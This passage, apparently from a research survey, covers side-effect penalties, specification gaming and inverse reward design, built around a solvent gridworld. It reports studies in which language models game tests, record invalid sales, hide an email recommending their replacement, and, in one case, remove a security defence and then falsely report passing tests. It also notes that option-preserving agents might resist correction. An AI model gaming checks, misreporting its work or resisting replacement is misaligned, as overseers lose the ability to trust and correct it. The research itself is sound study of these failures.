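This fits the solvent example if someone will eventually find out about the fumes. The robot should then avoid anything that would make the corrected task impossible. But the argument holds only if the correction arrives and the distribution includes rewards that depend on injuries. It also gives no special weight to harm that ends before the correction. Turner and colleagues haven't shown that AUP solves their problem exactly. They also warn that an agent that maximises its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it.

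Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grids, correcting the agent after ten steps. One was the box environment, and in the other the agent had to avoid bumping into a person walking back and forth. When the corrected objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher than an agent without a penalty. When the corrected objective was the exact opposite, AUP lost only 2 and 20 points. They regard the first result as unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass such tests.

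Random objectives gave a less favourable result. AUP did better on 78% of 1,000 random objectives in the box environment but on only 49% in the one with the person, where the median difference was −0.03. Turner and colleagues are unsure why. One possible explanation is that pushing a box into a corner limits what the agent can do later, whereas bumping into a person hardly does. If so, hurting people is exactly the kind of harm for which this justification is weakest. (The explanation is speculative.)

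### Whose options should the agent preserve?

Klassen and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, so it has lost nothing, but shorter agents can no longer use it. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues raise this as a general objection to relative reachability, AUP and future tasks, which all measure only the agent's own abilities. They argue that a side effect should be judged by how it affects others, and quote Amodei and colleagues' remark that there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes.

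Their alternative adds a term to the reward when the agent finishes in state s′:

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Each V is a possible value function for someone who acts later, P(V) is its probability, and V(s′) is the return that person can expect from s′. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much these returns count. A variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for helping them.

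In one experiment, two agents work at the same time and need the same key to make a box. This version uses the second agent's rewards instead of its value function. When α₂, the first agent's concern for the second, is below about 0.011, the first agent leaves with the key, and the agents score −24 and −123. When α₂ is between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score to −25 and raises the second agent's to −33.

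This approach could handle the fumes directly. If an injury lowers a bystander's expected return by 1 and γ = 0.95, the robot takes the detour once α₂ exceeds about 0.2, whether or not the injury affects anything the robot might do later. (This calculation is original.) But the designer now has to supply the bystanders and their value functions instead of a list of hazards, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution. A list of people and what they care about may be easier to transfer to a new environment, because people dislike being injured in any environment, whatever the cause.

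The older penalties, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and future tasks, are still open to the objection that they protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats this objection and gives limiting harm to others priority over the agent's task.

### A penalty in the solvent grid

With γ = 0.95, the tray route has a return of 0.774 and the detour 0.630. A penalty therefore makes the detour optimal once it lowers the return of the tray route by more than about 0.144. If the detour carries a 2% risk of lava, the figure is about 0.156. Without discounting or lava, any positive penalty is enough. (The examples in the rest of this section are original.)

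Whether relative reachability produces such a penalty depends on the state. Suppose that the state records injuries, that they are permanent, and that only two future states matter:

- A: the robot is at its charger and nobody is injured.
- B: the robot is at its charger and someone is injured.

The charger is four steps away over clean floor and eight steps away through the tray, both from the robot's starting square and from the goal. After the detour, A and B are exactly as reachable as they would be if the robot had done nothing, so the penalty is 0. After the tray route, A is out of reach, which contributes 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, and B is closer than before, which contributes 0. The average is 0.407. If the penalty applies once, on arrival, the tray route's return is 0.774 × (1 − 0.407β), which is below the detour's 0.630 when β exceeds about 0.46.

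The robot avoids the tray here without any rule about solvent or injuries, but only because an injury closes off A. The formula gives B the same weight as A, so being able to injure someone later counts as an option worth keeping. If the detour would permanently break a cup, and this closed off as many options as the injury does, the penalties would be equal. The robot would then take the shorter route and injure someone to save a few steps.

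If the state doesn't record people's health, A and B are the same state and the penalty is 0 at every β. The robot might still avoid the tray by luck. For example, if driving through it spilled solvent that the robot couldn't put back, the penalty would apply to the spill. That protection would disappear if the tray were refilled automatically.

AUP also requires the injury to change how much the agent can expect to earn from at least one auxiliary reward. With a single auxiliary reward learned from images, as in SafeLife, the injury would have to change that one expected reward. The agent must learn that the injury has this effect before the penalty can work. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

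### Temporary injuries and absent people

Now suppose that people made ill by the fumes recover by themselves six steps after the robot arrives. The robot can drive to the charger in four steps and wait two more, so A is six steps away instead of four. A's contribution falls from 0.815 to 0.95⁴ − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.079, and the average is about 0.040. To make the robot take the detour, β would have to exceed about 4.7, ten times the earlier figure. If everyone recovers within four steps, the penalty is 0 and no value of β will make the robot take the detour.

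Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli consider it a strength of AUP that it barely penalises changes the agent can easily reverse. They prove that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, the best returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. A small penalty is sensible for moving a crate, which the agent can later put back, but wrong for causing pain, because recovery doesn't undo what someone has already suffered.

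People can also be missing from the agent's model. If the fumes drift into the next room and injure someone the robot never observes, nothing in its representation changes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. A considerate agent has the same problem with anyone who isn't represented in its distribution of value functions. Klassen and colleagues add that an agent protecting one set of goals could do more damage to goals outside that set.

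These limits suggest that such penalties are better suited to protecting vases and furniture than to preventing toxic fumes. The 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* similarly describes the methods of its time as generally targeting effects that are "undesirable and significant, but not safety-critical".

### What would have happened otherwise?

A penalty also needs a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Even if the agent predicts the broken vase and is penalized for opening the door, it has no reason to close the door afterwards, because the baseline now includes the broken vase. Comparing with inaction from the start solves this,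 since the door would never have opened.

Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, so that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action and is never penalized for doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action. The designer still has to choose the reference action, either by fixing it in advance or by taking it from a baseline policy.

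Both inaction baselines go wrong when doing nothing is dangerous. In the earlier example, a pump releases gas unless the robot holds down a lid. If the gas injures people and inaction means standing still away from the lid, people get hurt in the baseline too, so the robot receives no penalty for letting it happen. AUP can be worse, because it can penalize the robot for preventing injuries. If holding down the lid keeps people healthy, it changes what the robot could achieve under the auxiliary rewards, and AUP penalizes the absolute value of that change.

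Krakovna and colleagues accept that a default course of action can have bad outcomes. They don't count these as side effects because the agent didn't cause them. The definition is reasonable, but it means a robot could cause no side effects while an unnamed hazard injures everyone in the building.

### Adding a penalty to a temporal-logic task

The experiments by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues use ordinary rewards, not formulas or reward machines. Combining their penalties with such specifications looks straightforward in principle. AUP's penalty depends only on the current state and action, so a designer could subtract it from the rewards of a general reward machine, but not from those of a simple one. If the penalty uses inaction from the beginning as its baseline, the software must also keep track of an imaginary agent that never acts.

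The future tasks should be states of the environment, not pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. Otherwise, reaching the goal would make every pair that includes "pending" unreachable, and the robot would incur a penalty for completing its task.

The designer must also decide how the penalty ranks against the task. If the detour carries a 2% risk of lava, a robot that may use the penalty only to break ties between equally satisfactory routes will still drive through the solvent. If the designer adds the penalty to the reward instead, someone has to choose β, and avoiding such choices was one of the main reasons to use formulas. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that gives the task priority but allows a fixed loss of performance, or slack, to reduce side effects. A slack of 0.02 would be just enough to permit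 the detour.

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, study side effects that depend on the whole run, like the gas that forms only when the robot carries bleach into acid. They decide against temporal logic, which can express such patterns, because someone would have to specify the patterns in advance, and that is impossible for effects nobody foresaw.

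They instead train a neural network on runs that people have labelled by severity, such as "none", "mild" or "severe". The network estimates the probability that a new run falls into each category, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping the probability of each kind of side effect below a chosen limit. The labels describe only the harm, so nobody has to identify its cause. A robot could learn from them to avoid the solvent, or to touch acid before bleach. But the network needs examples of harmful runs, which Low and colleagues got in their experiments by first training a policy that ignored side effects. In the solvent grid, that would mean letting the robot drive through the tray until someone reported the injuries.

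## How specification gaming differs from harm through an unnamed hazard

A robot that drives through the solvent satisfies its formula and injures people. Many researchers would call this specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its objective. Whether the term fits depends on the definition. The definition matters because better detectors can stop some kinds of gaming but cannot prevent harm from a hazard the specification doesn't name.

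### A broad definition and a narrow one

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

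Both examples also fit a narrower definition, in which the agent obtains a label without the thing that the label stands for. A raised bottom face stood for "stacked", and a convincing image stood for "grasped". Hiding something from a detector counts too, as when a robot covers its lava sensor before driving over lava. (The wording of this definition is original.)

Under the narrow definition, the solvent run is not gaming. The robot really is at the goal when it gets the label {goal}, it never touches lava, and the vocabulary has no proposition for solvent that the robot could exploit. Under the broad definition, the answer depends on what the designer intended. The run is gaming if the designer wanted the robot to reach the goal without injuring anyone, but if the designer wanted only a robot at the goal, the run achieved that and the injuries are a side effect. Most designers would say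 they wanted the robot to get there without injuring anyone, even if they had never thought about fumes.

Krakovna and colleagues favour the broad definition. They attribute some gaming to details that "simply never occurred to the designer", and they treat the choice of training environment as part of the specification. An earlier paper by Leike and colleagues, which shares four authors with the 2020 article, is closer to the narrow definition because it lists side effects and reward gaming as separate problems.

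Whether a case is classed as specification gaming or as harm through an unnamed hazard affects what people expect from more capable agents. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In the solvent run, the robot just takes the shortest route, which requires no intricate loophole, so a weak algorithm is dangerous too. The classification also affects how to read statistics, because a survey that counts only false labels doesn't measure how often agents do harm while completing their tasks properly.

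### Three runs by the same robot

Suppose the goal square has a green mat, and the goal detector is a camera under the robot that returns "goal" whenever the floor below is green. The discount factor is 0.95, as before. Three different target grids lead to three different runs (these examples and the test below are original):

- **The solvent run.** The robot drives through the tray and reaches the mat in 6 steps, for a return of 0.77. The fumes injure people.
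- **The towel run.** Someone has left a green towel on the floor, three steps from the start. The robot drives onto it, gets the label {goal} and stops, for a return of 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Nobody is hurt, but the robot is not at the goal.
- **The paint run.** There is no towel, but a tin of green paint stands beside a pale carpet. The robot knocks over the tin and drives onto the green patch, which takes four steps and gives a return of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. The carpet is ruined.

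According to the detectors, all three runs satisfy F goal AND G NOT lava, but with correct labels only the solvent run does. In the towel and paint runs, the correct label at every step is {}, so F goal is false. A person who checked whether the robot had reached the goal would catch those two runs but approve the solvent run.

The paint run is narrow gaming, and it also does harm through an unnamed hazard because neither the paint nor the carpet has a proposition. The two problems can therefore occur together, although the solvent and towel runs show that each can occur alone.

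### A test that separates them

We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the agent would still act this way if the damage did not occur, and whether it would if the detector were perfect.

"Damage" here means the physical change, whether or not anyone minds it. The robot would still spill the paint if the carpet were worthless, but not if the paint left no colour. A "perfect" detector gives correct labels whatever the robot does to it. This matters because an agent can also interfere with the mechanism that computes its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. Both questions assume an agent trained from scratch under the changed conditions, since an existing policy might repeat its old behaviour.

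| Run | Same behaviour without the damage? | Same behaviour with a perfect detector? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | Yes | Yes | A proposition for solvent, or a penalty that responds to the injuries |
| Towel | Yes, as there is no damage | No | A better goal detector |
| Paint | No | No | A better goal detector; a rule or penalty against the spill helps only partly |
| Glass | No | Yes | A proposition for the glass, or a penalty for breaking it |

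The last row covers the remaining combination of answers. A glass panel blocks the 6-step route, and the robot smashes it to reach the real goal. If the panel could not break, the robot would take the detour. The damage is a means to an end, as in the paint run, but the robot reaches the real goal, so this is not narrow gaming.

A side-effect penalty would not prevent the towel run, because stopping on a towel changes almost nothing. It may even make the robot more likely to choose the towel over the real goal. A rule against spilling paint would protect the carpet, but the camera would still accept any green floor, so the robot would use a towel if it found one. A better detector would remove the reason to spill paint or stop on a towel.

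However, fixing the detector can expose an unnamed hazard. Suppose the grid with the towel also has the solvent tray on the route to the real goal. While the towel gives the robot a return of 0.90, it never goes near the tray. Once the camera can distinguish the towel from the mat, the best return is 0.77, for the route through the solvent. The fix stops the gaming, but the robot now takes a route that harms people.

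### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent that behaves like the robot on the towel. The agent works in a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so either method earns credit. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

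An agent trained on the sensor for 500 episodes covered two squares and delivered nothing. Its sensor score was 23 out of a possible 24, and its true reward was 0. (The score starts at 20, so covering two squares should raise it only to 22. The reported figures leave the other point unexplained.)

Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it ended the episode holding undelivered dirt. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, again with a sensor score of 23. The penalty may not fully explain the improvement, because this agent also trained for 800 episodes and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

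Osei proves that in every episode, the rise in the sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The penalty therefore exactly measures the gap between apparent and real cleaning. The proof works because dirt that the agent leaves alone changes neither side of this equation, and the agent either delivers any other dirt, covers it or is still holding it at the end. In a real room, a robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, and a penalty written only for covering and holding dirt would miss that. The experiment used a single layout, so it provides no evidence about reuse in a new one.

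### When a false label doesn't pay

Detector errors don't always lead to gaming. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining agent that cannot reliably tell gold from less valuable ore. If it wrongly decides that it has found gold, it heads for the depot, fails its task and loses its reward, so it has a reason to be careful. The towel, by contrast, earns the robot a reward because the same camera produces the label and determines the reward.

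A designer can use this difference by scoring training runs with something more reliable than the robot's own detector. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, for example, gives the agent a separate signal of whether it has achieved the goal, in addition to its labels. Such a signal for arrival would stop the towel run, but in the solvent run it would confirm that the robot had arrived.

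### Do formal specifications reduce gaming?

Several researchers recommend formal specifications partly as a defence against gaming. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, describe a robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and so learns to make messes first. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, adopt temporal logic because agents can score highly on a hand-written reward without doing what the user wanted. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe formal languages as unambiguous. These arguments are partly right, because a formula defines exactly which traces count as success, and maximising the probability of satisfying it avoids some bad trade-offs. But making a specification more precise does not add a missing proposition or correct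 a false label.

The messy robot illustrates both sides. With a reward for each mess it cleans up, more messes mean more reward. Now suppose its task is "eventually the office is clean and stays clean". Extra messes then earn nothing, but a robot that makes a mess and cleans it up still satisfies the formula. To forbid this, the designer needs a proposition for making a mess. (This analysis is original.)

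Li and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated arm that must reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. They turned the formula into a reward called the robustness degree, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and grows with the margin. For the arm, it is the smallest of several margins, including the arm's distance from each obstacle. The arm learned faster than with hand-written rewards and ended up with better policies, as measured by the robustness degree. This is evidence that the reward is good at producing runs that satisfy the formula, but not that it reduces gaming, because the formula itself is the measure of success. A glass beaker on the table would not affect the score unless the designer had included its position.

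### A bad trade-off that logic can fix

In the main example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each round. An electrical wire hangs across the path between two of the rooms. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance that the attempt disables the robot. An agent that maximises discounted reward takes the risk because the shorter route brings in rewards faster. Hahn and colleagues add a logical condition that the robot must keep completing rounds forever, and give this condition priority over the reward. The robot then learns to avoid the wire.

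This works because the wire is a task-blocking hazard. Suppose that fixing it never damaged the robot but gave a bystander an electric shock. The robot could then patrol forever with probability 1 by either route, so the reward would decide between them, and it favours the shorter one. (This variation is original.)

Hahn and colleagues suggest a similar repair for an example that Krakovna and colleagues also use, a boat that circles to hit targets instead of finishing its race. They would require the boat to finish eventually and let it maximise its reward within that limit. This rules out circling forever, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so a boat that circles a thousand times before finishing also meets the condition, and gets more reward for the extra targets. (This objection is original.) Hahn and colleagues think gaming cannot be eliminated in advance, but that detecting it can reveal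 constraints the designer left out.

Gaming can occur inside a formal language. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs and rewards those that a verifier can confirm. The annotation "ensures true" is precise and always correct, but it gives no information about the program. It can outscore a serious attempt that fails verification, so the training gives such annotations a reward of 0.

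### Gaming by language models

Much of the recent evidence on gaming comes from language models that receive their tasks in English, not from agents trained on temporal-logic formulas. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They built eight settings:

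| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
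| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that will supposedly score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that brings a high reward |

Every tested frontier model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Averaged over models, gaming was most common in the easy coding problems, the revealed-score questions and the sales task.

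Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings, which include data entry. Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination, since some untrained models struggled with the more complicated tasks and never got far enough to cheat.

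Raising reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models' rates, however, were highest or tied for highest with no reasoning.

Instructions reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. When the prompt told models to skip an impossible data-entry task, Grok's gaming rate fell to 7% and every other model's fell below 3%. A similar instruction worked less well in the coding tasks. Explicitly forbidding the relevant exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the coding tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use because people won't know every exploit in advance. A designer who has to list hazards in a formula faces the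 same difficulty.

These rates don't transfer to robots trained on formulas, because a language model can read a description of its grader and reason about it, while the robot on the towel only needs to come across the towel during training. More generally, though, rewarding a measured result in training can make an agent more likely to exploit the measure, so a designer should not count on a faulty goal detector going unnoticed. The study is less informative about the solvent run, because none of its settings involves a model that completes its task properly while doing harm through something nobody mentioned.

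### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Some gaming starts with a task that no honest solution can satisfy, like the coding problems with a wrong test. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to detect such tasks before an agent runs. In one of their examples, a corrupted test led a coding agent to remove a security defence that the task required it to preserve. The agent then reported that all tests passed. As in the paint run, the damage itself produces the favourable label.

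SpecGuard uses language models to translate the task into Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour. Another translates the tests. A third connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. If none can, SpecGuard produces a proof that anyone can recheck without trusting the models. For example, one task requires four-digit years, such as "0001" for year 1, but the corrupted test expects "001".

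Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 software tasks with one test altered to contradict the description. The highest detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the highest rate of formal proof was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged them directly. Part of this difference arises because SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" for another 34.9%. SpecGuard also wrongly flagged 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for direct judgement.

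The proofs apply to the translations, which may not match the original task. An expert examined 60 translations and judged 52 faithful. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of 22 real contradictions from public software projects.

SpecGuard cannot reveal an omission that the description and the tests share. A conflict exists only if one of them demands something that the other rules out, and a requirement missing from both demands nothing. Take the description "reach the goal and avoid lava" and the formula F goal AND G NOT lava. They are perfectly compatible, and the run through the solvent satisfies both. A more faithful translation would not help, because it would reproduce the omission. (Applying the check to this task is an original thought experiment. SpecGuard itself handles only programs whose behaviour consists of inputs and outputs, so it would not cover effects such as fumes.)

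An omission is easier to notice when it occurs in only the description or only the test. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, one description covered stacking matrices, but the test checked a multiplication. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right verdict in such cases, and that verdict could prompt someone to ask what the program should do. For the solvent, someone would first have to write a test that mentions injuries or fumes.

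## Treating the specification as evidence of what the designer meant

A designer who wrote `F goal AND G NOT lava` (eventually reach the goal and never enter lava) for a grid without solvent never had to decide whether the robot may drive through solvent. A robot that follows the formula literally will treat solvent as allowed. It could instead infer which objectives would have led a sensible designer to write this formula for that grid. Some of those objectives forbid driving through solvent, so a careful robot would avoid it until it had more evidence of what the designer meant.

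*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turned this idea into a method for inferring rewards. Lava is the danger the designer forgot in the paper's main example, whereas it is the named danger in the solvent grid.

### From a written reward to a range of possible ones

Inverse reward design starts with a designer who writes a reward function for a particular training environment, the source environment. Its central assumption is that the designer is more likely to write a given reward function if the behaviour it produces in that environment is good by the true objective. The method assumes nothing about how the reward function performs in other environments.

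The reward for a run ξ is a weighted sum of features, w · f(ξ), where f(ξ) might count the run's steps on grass, on dirt and so on. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w the true weights. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × E[w · f(ξ)]),

where the average is over the runs that a robot trained on w̃ would produce in the training environment. The number β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the designer chooses at random, and a large β means that the designer almost always picks one of the best options.

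Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each candidate w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · f̃) / Z(w).

Here f̃ is the average of f(ξ) over those runs, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave a high reward to every run would seem well supported, even though it would give the designer no reason to write w̃ rather than another reward.

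### Three candidate weights for solvent

Suppose that a run in the solvent grid earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.05 for each step, and earns w if it enters the tray. There is no discounting. The designer wrote a weight of 0 for the tray, which has the same effect as leaving solvent out. The robot considers three possible true weights, +1, 0 and −1, and gives each a prior probability of 1/3. It also supposes that the designer could have written any of the three. (The numbers in this example are original.)

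The source grid has no tray, so the robot would have taken the same 6 steps there whichever weight the designer had written. Each weight was an equally good choice, so the posterior equals the prior.

The result is different if the source grid had a tray on the 6-step route. A robot trained on a weight of 0 or +1 would have driven through it, and one trained on −1 would have taken the 10-step detour. With β = 5, the probabilities are:

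| True weight w | Chance of writing 0, no tray in source | Posterior | Chance of writing 0, tray in source | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A designer who wanted the robot to avoid solvent would almost certainly have written −1 for a grid where the tray was in the way. If the source environment had a tray on the route, a 0 is therefore strong evidence that the designer did not want the robot to avoid solvent. If it had no tray, the 0 is no evidence either way. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs a record of the source environment as well as the reward, and people who reuse a specification would have to pass that record on with it.

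### Planning against the worst candidate

The posterior doesn't determine what the robot should do. With no tray in the source, its two routes in the target grid have these returns:

| True weight w | Through the tray | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | −0.3 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards drives through the tray. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the average reward, which here is the reward the designer wrote. They therefore draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the run that does best under the worst weights in the sample. A robot that plans this way takes the detour if the sample includes a weight of −1, which ten draws would miss only about 2% of the time.

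Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the software measured every run relative to the run through the tray. The tray route would then score 0 under all three candidates, while the detour would score −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8. The detour's lowest score would be worse than the tray route's, so the robot would drive through the solvent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour in the training environment. In the example, that behaviour is the 6-step run over clean floor, and measuring against it makes the detour the better choice again.

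They also compared taking the worst case once for a whole run with taking it separately at every step. The per-step method is more pessimistic, since a different candidate can be the worst at each step, and it was also much more reliable. They suggest this is because the sample then needs only one candidate that gives a bad weight to each type of terrain, whereas the whole-run method needs a single candidate that gives bad weights to all of them.

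With this method, the robot avoids the tray because the value of entering it is uncertain. The injuries don't have to affect the robot's options, so it still avoids the tray if the people recover quickly or are in another room. Attainable utility preservation does depend on such an effect, because it penalises changes in what the agent can do.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld they call Lavaland. The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but she writes her reward for training maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs that touch lava, for robots that use inverse reward design and for one that takes the written reward literally.

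There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot has to go on | What goes wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written weight for lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | A reward predictor fitted to the three safe terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
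| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, with a reward based on a classifier for the three safe terrains | The classifier has to call lava grass, dirt or target |

Only the last two conditions involve an unnamed hazard in the strict sense. In the side-effects condition, the robot has a lava detector but the designer had no reason to set its weight, much as a formula can leave out an available proposition. In the reward-hacking condition, lava can be mislabelled as the target. The two sensors always agreed in training, so rewards that rely on either one remain plausible, and the cautious robot heads for a target that both recognise.

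In the conditions without an indicator, the terrain type determines the mean and variance of the 50 numbers. Alice's intended reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw-observation condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of these terrains and fitted a linear function to predict the reward from the 50 numbers.

Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both of the simpler conditions and did nearly as well with raw observations. This is good evidence that a robot can avoid a danger without anyone naming it. But the setting was favourable, because with only 5% lava the robot could usually find a route like those in the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method by comparing several on the first two conditions, so the results there may somewhat overstate how well the approach works.

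### Why classified terrain was harder

Every method did worse with classifier features. The literal robot suffered because a map has several lava squares, and the classifier only has to mistake one of them for the target to attract the robot. If each square had a 10% chance of this error, a map with five lava squares would contain at least one false target 41% of the time. (This calculation is original.)

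Inference was also harder for inverse reward design with the classifier. With raw observations, the written reward is already a linear function of the 50 numbers. With the classifier, the software has to find a linear function that reproduces behaviour planned on classified terrain, and estimate how uncertain that function is.

A labelling function is also a classifier, and its output is all the automaton receives. The robot in Lavaland could recover from its classifier's errors because its candidate rewards were functions of the 50 numbers. If they had been functions of the classifier's output, the robot could have represented uncertainty about how bad grass was, but not about whether a square labelled "grass" was really lava.

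### Beliefs over formulas

In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2020) represent uncertainty about a specification written in temporal logic. Their robot assigns a probability P(φ) to each formula φ in a finite set. These probabilities can come from demonstrations, which can be ambiguous. For example, if a teacher always puts the dishes on the table before the cutlery, the order could be a rule or a coincidence.

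A run may satisfy some of the formulas and violate others, so Shah and colleagues define four criteria for choosing among runs:

- Most likely: satisfy the formula with the highest probability and ignore the rest.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: score +P(φ) for each formula satisfied and −P(φ) for each one violated, and maximise the total.
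- Chance constrained: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches at least 1 − δ, drop the others, and apply the minimum-regret score to those that remain.

In one of their examples, three formulas with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 require the robot to visit W₀, W₁ and W₂, respectively. The most-likely criterion requires only W₀. Maximum coverage and minimum regret lead the robot to visit all three. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion drops W₁ because the other two formulas already have a total probability of 0.75.

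The criteria can also differ in which formulas they violate. Suppose two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid W₂, and a third with probability 0.8 requires it. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two and violates the third, while minimum regret does the opposite.

Shah and colleagues used a robot arm to set a dinner table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. The belief came from 30 demonstrations and covered 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. They ran 20,000 simulated episodes for each criterion they tested:

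| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations of the true formula | Different orders of placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so a robot that followed only that formula broke the rule about half the time. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the violations. Using a belief over several formulas can therefore compensate for a requirement missing from the most likely one.

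### What a belief in one vocabulary leaves out

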